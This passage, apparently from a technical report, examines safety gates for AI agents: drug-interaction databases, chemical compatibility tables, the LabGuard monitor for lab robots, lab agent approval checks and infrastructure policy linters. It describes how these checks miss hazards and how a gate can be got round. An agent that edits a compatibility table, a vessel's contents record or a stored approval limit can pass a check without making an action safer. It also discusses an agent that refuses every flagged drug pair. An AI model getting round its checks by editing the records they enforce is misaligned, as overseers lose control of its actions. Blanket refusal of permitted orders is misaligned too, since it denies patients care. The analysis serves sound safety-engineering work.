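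Scores have gone up since 2019. Co and colleagues put recent averages at about 75%, so about a quarter of simulated dangerous orders still get through without a correct alert. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals that met its standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), the standard requires prescribers to enter at least 85% of orders by computer and the system to alert on 60% of common serious errors, so a hospital could pass while missing 40% of the test's dangerous orders.

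Higher scores seem to go with less harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had about 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in their score. Hospitals that configure their alerts well may be more careful in other ways too, so the alerts probably don't explain the whole difference.

### Databases that disagree

The commercial databases overlap little. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, converted the tables of First Databank (FDB), Micromedex and Multum to RxNorm codes. Together the three listed 8.6 million different pairs of interacting products, and 79% of those pairs appeared in only one database. The total is large because it counts products, so a single interaction between a drug that comes in five strengths and one that comes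 in three produces 15 pairs.

The databases agreed much more on the most dangerous interactions. Fung and colleagues also checked the databases against a list of high-priority interactions from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that oversees health record standards, and each covered nearly all of the list.

Later comparisons covered smaller groups of drugs. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022) covers medicines that these patients take, and *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) covers six blood thinners in Swiss practice. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) uses real prescriptions that include blood thinners. Yaowaluk and colleagues checked for interactions between 50 common medicines and 38 antidotes,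 which treat poisoning and overdose. The overlap for antidotes below is calculated from the counts for each database.

| Drugs | Databases | Interactions in at least one | In all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis patients' medicines | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 318 (19%) |
| Six oral blood thinners | Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ | 2,496 | 330 (13%) |
| Prescriptions with blood thinners | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 107 (9%) |
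| Antidotes and common medicines | Micromedex, WebMD | 154 | 64 (42%) |

Much of the disagreement between databases may concern weak or theoretical interactions, so low overlap doesn't prove that any one database misses many serious dangers. WebMD, which writes for the general public, lists an interaction between sodium bicarbonate and the blood-pressure drug lisinopril that Micromedex omits. But Yaowaluk and colleagues also found significant interactions missing from WebMD. In the multiple sclerosis comparison, three interactions that MediQ rated as severe were absent from Stockley's.

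Databases also grade the same pair differently. Of the 107 pairs that all three databases listed in the 2026 comparison, Micromedex rated 65 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. If a developer told an agent to block every major interaction, the agent would block nearly four times as many of these pairs with Micromedex as with Lexicomp. In the multiple sclerosis comparison, MediQ rated as mild 110 interactions that Stockley's rated as severe.

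For antidotes, Yaowaluk and colleagues report a kappa of −0.126 between Micromedex and WebMD. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the two databases seem to agree less than chance would produce. That probably overstates the problem. The 50 medicines and 38 antidotes form 1,900 pairs, and if the calculation used only the 154 that at least one database listed, it left out every pair that neither listed. The databases also agreed on many of the most severe interactions. Of the 24 pairs in WebMD's top two severity grades, 19 were also in Micromedex's top two. Micromedex put 71 pairs in its top two, so the larger difference is in how often each database rates a pair as severe.

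An agent with access to two databases could block an order when either one flags it, which would catch more dangerous prescriptions but also cause more false alarms. Asking a model to resolve disagreements between the databases may have much the same effect. Yaowaluk and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assign a single severity grade to each of the 19 drug pairs, and where the databases disagreed, the models generally chose the harsher grade. But the prompt had told them to prefer the harsher grade when uncertain, so the result is weak evidence about the models' own judgment.

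### What a list of pairs leaves out

Commercial products cover more than interactions between two drugs. Medi-Span also screens for excessive doses, allergies, duplicate therapy, wrong routes and conflicts with the patient's diagnosis, age, pregnancy or genes. An agent connected only to a table of interacting drug pairs has none of these checks. *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* (2025), a review, notes that rule-based interaction systems typically ignore age, organ function and genetics.

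A table of drug pairs cannot catch a tenfold overdose of digoxin, a heart drug, which is dangerous even if the patient takes nothing else. Dose can also determine whether a pair is acceptable. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) gives the example of the antidepressant citalopram and omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid. A patient who needs both should take no more than 20 mg of citalopram a day.

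Kidney function raises a similar problem. The antibiotic nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for a patient whose kidneys have nearly failed, whatever other drugs she takes. To apply this rule, the checker needs a recent laboratory result. The hospitals in Classen and colleagues' 2023 sample missed almost half of the test prescriptions of this kind.

Some dangers involve three drugs. Doctors use the name "triple whammy" for a painkiller such as ibuprofen combined with an ACE inhibitor, which lowers blood pressure, and a diuretic, which makes the body shed water. Together they can cause acute kidney injury, especially in older patients. Leapfrog's guidance lists two of the three pairs among the low-priority combinations that should not interrupt a doctor. These are ibuprofen-type painkillers with thiazide diuretics, and the thiazide hydrochlorothiazide with captopril, an ACE inhibitor. This advice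 is reasonable for each pair, since constant warnings about common combinations would make the important ones easier to miss. But if a hospital follows it and checks only pairs, the only alert left that could reveal the trio is the one for the painkiller and the ACE inhibitor, which would not mention the diuretic, so a rule for this hazard has to check the whole medication list.

Checkers also miss any medicine missing from the patient's record, including herbal remedies, drugs from another clinic and tablets bought without a prescription. WebMD's checker accepts herbal supplements, but someone has to enter them. The Leapfrog test can't measure this problem because its fictitious patients come with complete lists of their medicines, so checkers probably catch fewer dangerous prescriptions for real patients than the scores suggest. An agent could ask the patient about other medicines before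 each order, which busy doctors often have no time to do, but it would depend on the patient's memory.

### What overrides mean for an agent

Doctors can dismiss most of these alerts and usually do. Merative cites a study in which physicians overrode 95% of interaction alerts, as well as earlier estimates ranging from 33% to 96%. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI* cites override rates of up to 90% even for severe interactions. The estimates vary partly because some hospitals leave more trivial alerts switched on than others.

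An override is often the right decision. In the 2026 comparison of blood thinner prescriptions, the recommended management for the 107 shared pairs varied by database:

| Recommended management | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid or replace a drug | 25 | 16 | 14 |
| Adjust the dose or schedule | 23 | 4 | 18 |
| Use with caution | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor only | 40 | 74 | 71 |
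| No action | 1 | 13 | 4 |

For most of these pairs, the advice in all three databases let the patient take both drugs. A doctor who dismisses the alert and orders a blood test has followed the database's advice, but the hospital's log still shows an override. Only someone who reads the patient's chart can judge whether an override was appropriate.

An agent that cancelled the order at every alert would refuse all 107 of these pairs, although the databases list at most 25 as combinations to avoid. Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, applied NDF-RT, a public US drug terminology, to 35.5 million pairs of medicines that patients had received together. It would have flagged 808,285 of them, or 2.3%. A patient on ten medicines has 45 pairs, so at that rate she would have about one flagged pair on average, and the agent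 might refuse to renew a combination that she has taken safely for years.

Doctors can manage some serious interactions. The antibiotic Bactrim can raise the level of the blood thinner warfarin and cause bleeding. Leapfrog's guidance recommends an alert for this pair but not a hard stop, since a doctor can monitor the patient's clotting, lower the warfarin dose or choose another antibiotic. The guidance reserves hard stops for a few cases where no benefit could outweigh the risk, such as combining the migraine drug sumatriptan with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant.

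A better rule would act on the entry's management field instead of on whether an alert exists. If the entry recommends avoiding the combination, the gate blocks the order. If it recommends a dose limit, the gate compares the dose. If it recommends monitoring, the gate lets the order through only when the agent also orders the blood test. Many hospitals switch alerts off because doctors get tired of them. An agent doesn't tire, so it could work with far more alerts on than a doctor would accept, and might get closer to the 94% that Medi-Span achieved in the laboratory.

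The databases disagree about management nearly as much as about severity, so a gate built this way reflects the choices of one company's editors. Also, if the agent passes every difficult case to a clinician, the clinician will face as many alerts as before and probably start approving them without reading them.

### Drug data as a service for agents

Database companies now sell access designed for agents. In April 2026, First Databank launched MedProof MCP, a server that gives agents access to its drug database through the Model Context Protocol. The server supplies information such as drug interactions and dosing guidance, according to *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (2026) by HLTH, a healthcare events company. HLTH names Artera, which runs a communication platform for patients, as an early adopter. Artera wants to use the server with its own agents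 in several hospital record systems.

First Databank also plans a product called Script Agent, which would listen to a consultation and turn it into a structured prescription. If the software misheard a drug's name, the database would check the wrong drug, and the check would pass if that drug interacted with nothing on the patient's list. A clinician would still have to confirm the drug, the dose and the list of current medicines, because the database has no record of what the doctor meant to prescribe.

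Wolters Kluwer claims that its competing product, Medi-Span Expert AI, delivers Medi-Span's content in a structured form, with tools that guide how a model interprets it and a way to see which content the model used. The company's page, *Automated medication workflows call for structured, AI-ready intelligence*, cites failures of general-purpose models, including a 34% error rate when they generate medication orders, but gives no error rate for Medi-Span Expert AI. HLTH's article about MedProof contains no test results either.

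The closest thing to an independent test is the study by Co and colleagues, though two of them were Wolters Kluwer employees and they tested the database without an agent. Even with good data, an agent still has to call the server, send the right drugs and act on the answer, and the experiments in the previous sections found failures at each of these steps. Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI applications for ordering medicines at least once a year with something like the Leapfrog test. For an agent, such a test should count the dangerous orders it actually places, since it may read an alert and ignore it, as well as the harmless orders it refuses.

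### Free sources after the public service closed

Until 2024, developers could also get interaction data free from the US government. The National Library of Medicine ended the interaction features of RxNav, its public drug browser, on 2 January 2024. RxNav had drawn on DrugBank, a drug database, and on the high-priority interaction list, with an added list of drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The Library still runs free services for drug names and classes, and offers a version that developers can install on their own computers. An agent can use these to identify drugs, but has to look up their interactions somewhere else.

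In a *Show HN* post on the technology forum Hacker News, bcfeen presents RxCheck as a replacement for the closed service. RxCheck uses DDInter 2.0, a database of drug interactions, and the ONC's high-priority list to return a severity and mechanism for any two drugs.

Another independent server, *drug-interaction-mcp*, uses government drug data. Its listing on Glama describes five tools for an agent: a check of one pair, a check of a medication list, a name lookup, dosing guidance from the label, and a search for drugs of the same class. The server grades interactions as contraindicated, major, moderate or minor. Its three sources are RxNorm, which covers drug names, and two government collections of drug labels, DailyMed and openFDA. Labels describe interactions in prose and do not use these four grades, so the server must interpret the text to assign them. The listing doesn't explain how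 it does this or report any test of the grades. They are therefore less trustworthy than the grades of a database whose editors publish their criteria.

Older evidence suggests that free sources miss many critical interactions. Peters and colleagues compared DrugBank and NDF-RT with a reference list of 360 such interactions, and each covered about 60%. The two sources overlapped by only 24% to 30%. Both have changed since 2015, so the 60% figure doesn't measure the coverage of today's servers, but it is far below the near-complete coverage of the ONC's list that Fung and colleagues found in commercial databases.

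The medication list tool on Glama's page accepts up to eight drugs and checks every pair, which makes 28 for a full list. Hospital inpatients often take more than eight, so an agent would have to split the list. If it sent twelve medicines as a group of eight and a group of four, the server would check only 34 of the 66 pairs. Both checks could find no interaction even if two drugs in different groups were dangerous together.

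## How many dangerous mixtures do chemical compatibility tables catch?

Drug-interaction databases list pairs of named drugs. Chemists work with far more substances, and nobody has tested most of the pairs. Chemical compatibility tables therefore sort substances into families and rate pairs of families. This lets a small table cover millions of mixtures, but each rating is generalised from a few well-studied members of each family.

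### Reactive groups

The best-known table belongs to CAMEO Chemicals, a free tool that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and Environmental Protection Agency provide for emergency crews and planners. Its predictions come from the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, which NOAA first released in 1998 and which also exists as a separate program. *CRW 2.0*, a paper by Johnson and Farr from about 2007, explains how the worksheet works. The database then held about 6,000 chemicals, so a table of every pair would have needed up to 18 million entries, many of them with little or no data.

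The Worksheet instead assigns each chemical to one or more reactive groups, whose members usually react in similar ways because they have similar structures. For example, it treats acrolein as both an aldehyde and an unsaturated hydrocarbon, and checks both groups. The 2007 version had 43 groups. NOAA's *Browse Reactive Group Datasheets* now lists 68, including one called "Insufficient Information for Classification". These 68 groups form about 2,300 pairs, including each group paired with itself.

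Hydrochloric acid and bleach show how a lookup works. Hydrochloric acid is a strong non-oxidising acid. Bleach contains sodium hypochlorite, and NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* for that compound describes hypochlorites as powerful oxidisers that produce highly toxic chlorine gas on contact with acids. The Worksheet's entry for non-oxidising acids and inorganic oxidising agents cites several reactions in which hydrochloric acid gives off chlorine. Some laboratories also keep short lists of incompatible substances for a single chemical. Northwestern University's *Chemical Incompatibility with Bleach (Sodium Hypochlorite)* (2019) names this pair and warns that the release of chlorine may be violent.

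To rate the pairs, Johnson and Farr's team chose four to ten simple compounds to represent each group and searched the literature for their hazardous reactions. Two documented reactions were usually enough to mark a pair of groups as hazardous. Where the literature was unclear, the team used their own chemical judgment. They also kept older warnings that had no citation unless they found a compelling reason to remove them. In total, 540 pairs were marked as hazardous, and 297 of those had at least one citation.

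If 43 groups make 946 pairs, about 57% of those pairs carried a warning. A check that blocked every flagged pair would therefore refuse more than half of all combinations. Johnson and Farr acknowledge a high false-alarm rate, which they accept because the tool is meant to predict the worst case. They report how many warnings have citations, but not what share of dangerous mixtures the table catches.

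### What the ratings leave out

The documentation describes most of the Worksheet's limits, but the entry below on order of addition is an inference from the fact that the program takes a list of chemicals and compares them in pairs.

| Factor | How the Worksheet treats it | Possible consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | It assumes concentrated solutions, pure solids or a substantial pressure of gas | A warning about a harmless trace |
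| Temperature and pressure | The ratings omit reactions above 100 °C or 3 atmospheres | No warning before the agent heats a mixture |
| Order of addition | The list of chemicals has no order | The same answer for adding acid to water and water to acid, though the latter can boil and spatter |
| Catalysts | The ratings assume that none is present | No warning that a third substance will speed up a reaction |
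| Three or more chemicals | It checks each pair separately | No warning about a hazard that needs all three |
| Speed and heat | It gives no numerical estimate | No way to judge how much cooling a reaction needs |

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), which distributes the Worksheet, describes a three-chemical hazard in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*. Glycerin and nitric acid react very little with each other, but adding sulfuric acid produces nitroglycerin, an explosive. The program checks the chemicals only in pairs, so it does not predict the explosive, much as a table of drug pairs misses the "triple whammy". AIChE notes that reactions between more than two chemicals are relatively uncommon in nature outside living things. This is less reassuring for a synthesis laboratory, where chemists add catalysts on purpose.

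When the program finds no hazard, it reports "No known hazardous reaction". AIChE believes that this is accurate for two chemicals, but advises users to read each chemical's datasheet and the supporting literature too. Even the two-chemical ratings have contained errors. AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2* reports that the program did not accurately predict hazardous reactions for a few combinations of groups, so the developers reviewed every combination and revised the faulty ones. An agent's gate would have the same errors until someone loaded the new version. Because the Worksheet is a standalone desktop program, a developer who loads its chart for a laboratory's chemicals into a gate has to export the chart again after every update, which is easy to forget.

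### Reactions that chemists want

Chemists often mix two substances because they react, whereas drug interactions are nearly always unwanted. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated laboratory where an agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems for turning p-toluidine, an amine, into a dye molecule. Two of the six contain sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. Northwestern's handout lists amines as incompatible with bleach, so a check based on it would have blocked 8 of the screen's 24 oxidant wells.

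Each well held only 0.2 mL of liquid, which at the stated concentration contains about 0.2 mg of p-toluidine. Experimental chemists had also reviewed the design. A table that assumes concentrated material treats this screen the same as the accidental mixing of two full bottles.

Johnson and Farr built the ratings mainly for spills and storage, and advise against using them as the only source for planned processes. They recommend confirming doubtful warnings through further literature, thermodynamic modelling or experiment. A sensible check on a synthesis agent would therefore block a flagged pair of chemicals unless a chemist had approved that reaction, at that scale, as part of the protocol. It would make no exception for unplanned mixing, such as pouring leftovers into a waste bottle.

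### Safety data sheets and hazard statements

Chemical suppliers provide a safety data sheet with each hazardous product, which has a section on reactivity and incompatible materials. University of Utah's *Sodium Hypochlorite (Bleach) Chemical Incompatibility* tells staff to check the sheets of everything in a mixture before adding bleach. The sheets are hard for a program to use because they are written in prose and often name classes of chemicals, such as "strong acids". Someone has to list the members of each class, as with the "macrolide antibiotics" on simvastatin's label.

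Hazard statements are easier to load because they use standard wording. They come from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals, and include phrases such as "highly flammable liquid and vapour". Most describe the dangers of a single substance, so they are a poor source of rules about mixtures.

LabGuard, the guard for laboratory robots described earlier, is an example of this. Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules for it, of which 62 were GHS statements from PubChem, a public chemical database. These mostly concerned exposure, ventilation, protective equipment, fire and waste. The rules for incompatible pairs came mainly from 20 entries in chemical safety references, along with some of the 50 rules that experts wrote for robots. The other 71 rules came from laboratory safety manuals. A robot with only the GHS statements might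 keep hydrochloric acid in a ventilated space, but little would stop it from pouring the acid into bleach.

### From a written rule to a blocked pour

LabGuard's bleach rule for hydrochloric acid starts as the sentence "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations". Before the robot starts work, a language model translates this sentence into the structured form described earlier. No language model runs inside the control loop.

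A compiler then turns the structured rule into a monitor, a small program that runs beside the robot's controller. The compiler uses the rule's type, chemical incompatibility, to select a check that the researchers have already written. It matches the two substances to entries in a registry and sets the monitor to run only on the actions named in the rule. It rejects the rule if a substance is not in the registry or if no check exists for that type of rule.

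Suppose the robot holds a beaker of hydrochloric acid and its controller proposes pouring it into a flask of bleach. The pour activates the monitor, which reads the contents of both containers and computes

compat(a, b) = 1 if b ∉ inc(a) and a ∉ inc(b), and 0 otherwise

where inc(a) is the registry's list of substances incompatible with a. The formula looks in both lists, so one entry under either substance is enough. Here the result is 0 and the rule's response is "block", so the robot does not pour. If the flask had been empty, the pour would have gone ahead and LabGuard would have recorded acid in the flask. A later attempt to add bleach to the same flask would then fail the check.

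The lookup doesn't calculate any chemistry. It returns 1 for every pair that nobody has listed, including pairs with a newly made compound.

### The replay test

Yang and colleagues tested the monitors on 100 scenarios they had scripted, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. They compared monitors built from perfect rules, which people had translated and checked, with monitors built from automatic translations. The simplest translator matched patterns in the text. The others used Qwen3-8B, an open model the researchers had trained on examples of translated rules. A hybrid version added pattern matching to identify the substances.

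| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms on 30 safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 7 | 1 |
| Text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained model | 41 | 7 |
| Hybrid | 41 | 7 |
| Perfect rules | 54 | 4 |

The hybrid's false-alarm count follows from its published precision of 85.4%.

Every version of LabGuard, even the one with perfect rules, missed the same 16 of the 70 unsafe scenarios. Catching them requires kinds of monitor that LabGuard lacks, such as one that tracks a reaction's heat. Automatic translation lost another 13, leaving coverage at 41 of 70, or about 59%. A better translator could recover those 13.

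Seven scenarios counted as caught even with no monitors, so the perfect rules added 47 catches and the trained model added 34.

Even perfect rules gave false alarms in 4 of 30 safe scenarios, or 13%. The difference between 4 and 7 false alarms is too small to rank the rule sources with confidence. The rate could be lower in ordinary work if the safe scenarios were deliberately similar to unsafe ones. At the same rate, a laboratory that carried out 500 safe operations a day would get about 67 unnecessary alarms.

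These percentages are not estimates for a real laboratory, because the same team wrote the rules, the monitors and the scenarios. The 77% for perfect rules partly reflects how many cases the team chose to include that fall outside the rule types. The scenarios also covered seven categories of hazard, and the published totals do not separate mixtures from the rest. Chemical incompatibility is the most common of LabGuard's 15 rule types, but it accounts for only 132 of the 812 training and test examples.

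The translations were often wrong in detail. When Yang and colleagues tested the hybrid on rules from a type of source it had not trained on, it reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100. The monitors still worked fairly well because the prewritten checks supply much of the missing detail once the right check runs on the right action. The exact-match figure somewhat understates accuracy, since it can count an equivalent condition as an error.

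### What the headline figure compares

LabGuard's abstract reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from simulated runs with monitors. The 39.5% is for rules that Qwen3-8B translated before its extra training, and the 23.8% is for rules from the hybrid. The drop therefore measures the benefit of a better translator, not the benefit of adding monitors to a laboratory without them.

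The untrained Qwen3-8B was also a weak baseline. Unsafe events occurred in 34.2% of runs with text patterns alone and in 32.4% with a larger untrained model, Qwen2.5-72B. Compared with either of these, the best translator's improvement is roughly 9 or 10 percentage points instead of 16, and almost a quarter of its runs still had an unsafe event.

Yang and colleagues compared runs with and without the safety layer in one pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a poor controller. The full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. A filter on the robot arm's movements helped most, cutting violations to 0.9 on its own, so the comparison is weak evidence about chemical rules.

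The scoring of this comparison is also unclear. The main text describes a scorer independent of the safety layer, but the appendix describes replaying the runs through the same monitors. If the appendix is correct, any hazard that the monitors cannot detect would not count as a violation.

The abstract also reports that the monitors intervened less than 0.5% of the time. This is a share of control steps, so it can't be compared with the false-alarm rate on the 30 safe scenarios. The pouring task had about 500 steps per run, so 0.5% could still mean two or three interventions per run.

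All of these tests took place in LabUtopia, a simulated lab. Yang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and robots need calibration.

### What the vessel already holds

The simulation gives LabGuard an exact list of what every container holds, which a real laboratory would have to work to get. An instruction to pour a beaker into a flask may not name any chemicals. Even if it names the acid in the beaker, it may not mention the bleach already in the flask that makes the mixture dangerous. A gate that reads only the agent's tool call cannot catch this hazard, however good its compatibility table is.

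LabGuard tracks the substance, volume, temperature and capacity of each registered container. It also uses the volumes to prevent overflows. After each permitted transfer, it updates the record, so the next check uses the new contents.

A real laboratory could keep the same record from barcodes and robot logs, but a log lists the transfers the robot attempted, including any that failed. In Liu and colleagues' screen, the agent flagged 2 of the 28 wells as possible failed sample transfers, and neither gave usable data. A record built from the planned transfers would probably have been wrong for both. An unrecorded addition by a person would be more dangerous, for instance if someone rinsed a flask with bleach and put it back on the rack without logging it.

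The University of Utah advises people never to add bleach to an unknown compound or solution. A gate could apply the same rule by blocking an action when a container's contents are not recorded. This would be stricter than LabGuard's lookup, which blocks only listed incompatibilities.

Reactions also change what a container holds. Johnson and Farr give the example of hydrofluoric acid and mercury oxide, which form mercury fluoride, a powerful oxidiser. If an agent later adds an organic solvent, the checker should compare the solvent with the new compound as well as the original two. The Worksheet's 2007 version did not predict products, so it could not run this second check. Version 4 predicts gases, such as hydrogen sulfide and nitrogen oxides when nitric acid is mixed with sodium hydrosulfide solution. These predictions help a gate decide whether a reaction needs ventilation but do not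 identify what remains in the flask. After a reaction, it may be safest to mark the contents as unknown until a person or an instrument has identified them.

Waste bottles are the hardest case because they collect leftovers from many experiments. A bottle with ten substances has 45 pairs to check, and each new substance adds at least ten more. The original ten also form 120 combinations of three, none of which the Worksheet rates.

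### What laboratory agents check before they act

The first well-known chemistry agents mostly checked individual molecules. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemCrow, from 2023, which connects a language model to tools for looking up structures, calculating properties, predicting reactions and planning syntheses. ChemCrow also has safety tools that compare a molecule with lists of controlled chemicals, look up whether it is explosive and summarise its hazards. These checks can stop an agent from planning the synthesis of a chemical weapon. They do not check combinations of chemicals, so they would not prevent a robot from mixing two ordinary reagents that react violently.

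More recent projects combine protocol writing with laboratory control. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) reports on 88 projects from a two-day hackathon in September 2025, more than 40 of which used agents. One of them, Catalyze, generates protocols, automates two laboratory platforms and produces a safety analysis. Such an analysis may help a chemist who reads it, but it protects against a robot's mistakes only if software or a person can stop the protocol in response. Some of the 88 projects treat human validation as essential for safety-critical laboratory tasks.

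In a review of language models in organic synthesis, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, place safety in a layer outside the model, along with device control and sensing. Liu and colleagues built a laboratory on this principle. Their agent chooses which samples to measure on a real instrument that separates and identifies chemicals, but it cannot send commands to the instrument directly. Its requests pass through several programs that it does not control:

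- The agent's own software checks the request's arguments, the emergency stop and the limits that a researcher has approved for the experiment.
- The laboratory's database service confirms that the sample exists and records the request.
- A service next to the instrument checks that the measurement method is on an approved list and that the instrument is free.
- After submission, the software checks whether the run started properly.

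The researcher approves the limits once, including the method, the volume, the number of injections and the wells the agent may use, and turns on a separate switch that lets the agent act. After that, the agent works without further approval. In the main experiment, it went 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. The software refused 12 requests, all within the first 52 minutes. One was an attempt to run a sample before the researcher had switched the agent on.

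None of these checks uses a chemical compatibility table. That is reasonable for an agent that only measures finished samples, but an agent that mixed the reagents itself would need one. The checks confirm that the agent has permission and that the instrument is ready, so a request to pour acid into bleach could pass them.

Liu and colleagues also found a way around their own approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the experiment, the researcher asked for every well to be measured, which required raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface couldn't amend an approved limit, so the change went directly into the stored record, skipping the approval step. The researcher had asked for this change, but the gate enforces whatever limit is in the record, so any person or program that can write to the record can change what the gate allows. Similarly, an agent that can edit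 a compatibility table or the list of what each vessel contains can pass the check without making the mixture any safer.

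## What do infrastructure policy linters catch, and what do they miss?

A laboratory gate often has to rely on a guess about what a flask already holds. Cloud infrastructure is easier to check because engineers describe it in text files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. Terraform, the tool in most of the studies below, compares these files with its state file, a record of what it has already created. It then produces a plan that lists everything it would create, change or delete to make the cloud match the files. Once someone approves the plan, Terraform carries it out by sending commands to the cloud provider. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, reads similar files called manifests.

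### Rules for files and rules for plans

A linter searches the files for settings on a built-in list of bad practices. Checkov, KICS, Terrascan and Trivy all work this way. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, a study of AI repairs to infrastructure code, uses Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_8 as an example. The rule covers launch configurations, which are templates for creating Amazon servers. In simplified form, it reads:

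fail unless root_block_device.encrypted = true

A template that doesn't mention encryption fails, because the disk would normally store its data unencrypted. The linter reads only the file, so it can run before anyone connects to the cloud, but it misses settings made elsewhere. Amazon customers can turn on encryption for every new disk in an account, and for those who have, this finding would be a false alarm.

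A policy engine evaluates rules that an organisation writes itself, and it can apply them to a computed plan. Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *ARPACCINO*, describe Open Policy Agent (OPA) as the de facto standard. Sentinel is the equivalent for the enterprise products of HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform. In Rego, OPA's language, a rule against deleting a production database could look like this:

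```
deny contains msg if {
    r := input.resource_changes[_]
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    r.change.before.tags.environment == "production"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("This plan deletes %s", [r.address])
}
```

The rule goes through the planned changes, picks out Amazon databases with a "production" tag, and denies the plan if it would delete one. It also catches replacements. Terraform can't make some changes to an existing database, so it deletes the old one and creates a new one, and the plan lists both actions. A linter that reads only the configuration files can't apply this rule because the files describe what should exist, not what Terraform is about to remove. The rule misses production databases that nobody has tagged.

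Sentinel has three levels of enforcement. An advisory rule only warns, a soft-mandatory rule blocks unless an authorised person overrides it, and a hard-mandatory rule always blocks. A soft-mandatory rule seems right for database deletions, as long as the agent can't use the override.

### How many known misconfigurations linters find

OPA's coverage depends entirely on the rules each organisation writes, so independent comparisons focus on linters. Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) tested ten linters in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*. They collected 79 security recommendations, 67 from published guidelines and 12 from their own experience. For each, they wrote manifests that were secure except for one deliberate violation. A linter got credit if it flagged the right line in at least one version of the violation.

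The table shows six of the ten. The last column gives the estimated share of counted alerts that pointed to the planted violation, calculated from the published coverage and F1 scores.

| Linter | Built-in Kubernetes rules | Violations found, of 79 | Permission violations found, of 26 | Alerts on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54% | 12 | about 100% |
| Trivy | 169 | 53% | 10 | about 100% |
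| Polaris | 44 | 52% | 7 | 68% |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43% | 3 | 55% |
| Checkov | 113 | 38% | 5 | about 100% |
| Terrascan | 35 | 32% | 1 | about 100% |

Even the best linter missed nearly half of the violations. The linters were particularly weak at catching problems with permissions, which control what a program or person may do inside the cluster. More rules did not guarantee better coverage. Kubescape had the most rules but found fewer violations than Polaris, which had 44.

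Running several linters helps. Together, the nine that assign severities flagged at least 61 of the 79 violations (77%). Real coverage is probably lower, because linter developers often write rules from the same guidelines that most of the test came from.

The linters also disagreed about severity, much as drug databases do. When a manifest didn't stop a container from writing to its own file system, one linter rated the problem as informative and another as critical. On a ten-point scale, Checkov's ratings averaged 2.3 points below those of three human experts. A gate that blocked only findings Checkov rated as high would therefore let through some that the experts considered serious.

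For Terraform, the only comparison I found dates from August 2021. According to the copy indexed by Ecosyste.ms, KICS caught 94% of the test cases for Amazon's cloud, Terrascan 73% and Checkov 69%. For Microsoft's Azure, Checkov caught 47%, KICS 23% and Terrascan 8%. The linter versions tested are long out of date, but the gap between clouds is a reason to test a linter on the services an agent will use. Terrascan's developers archived it in November 2025, so it will fall behind as providers add services.

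The near-perfect scores in the last column of the table come from manifests that Krieger and colleagues built to be secure apart from one fault, so there was little else to flag. They did not test manifests without a fault, so the scores don't measure how often linters raise false alarms in ordinary work. In practice, many alerts are correct but unhelpful. In a comparison of Terraform scanners on a security blog, christophetd gives the example of an alert about a storage bucket that a company wants to be publicly readable because it holds the images for its website.

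### Hazards that are not in the file

Linters mostly target insecure settings. Deletions, costs and outages depend on facts outside the file.

| Hazard | What a check has to read |
|---|---|
| An unencrypted disk or an open network port | The file |
| The deletion or replacement of a database | The plan, computed from an accurate state file |
| An unexpectedly large bill | The plan and the provider's prices |
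| A server type that is unavailable in the chosen region | The provider, or a trial deployment |
| An outage because other systems rely on a changed network | The live system and its traffic |

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a trial deployment finds errors that syntax checks miss. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, wrote templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, and the researchers deployed them to an empty test account. Of the templates that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed to deploy. The most common error was a parameter with no value, often because the template assumed that a network or an access key already existed.

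Successful deployment is weak evidence of security. On average, deployed templates passed 75.3% of Checkov's individual checks, but only 8.4% of the templates with applicable checks passed all of them.

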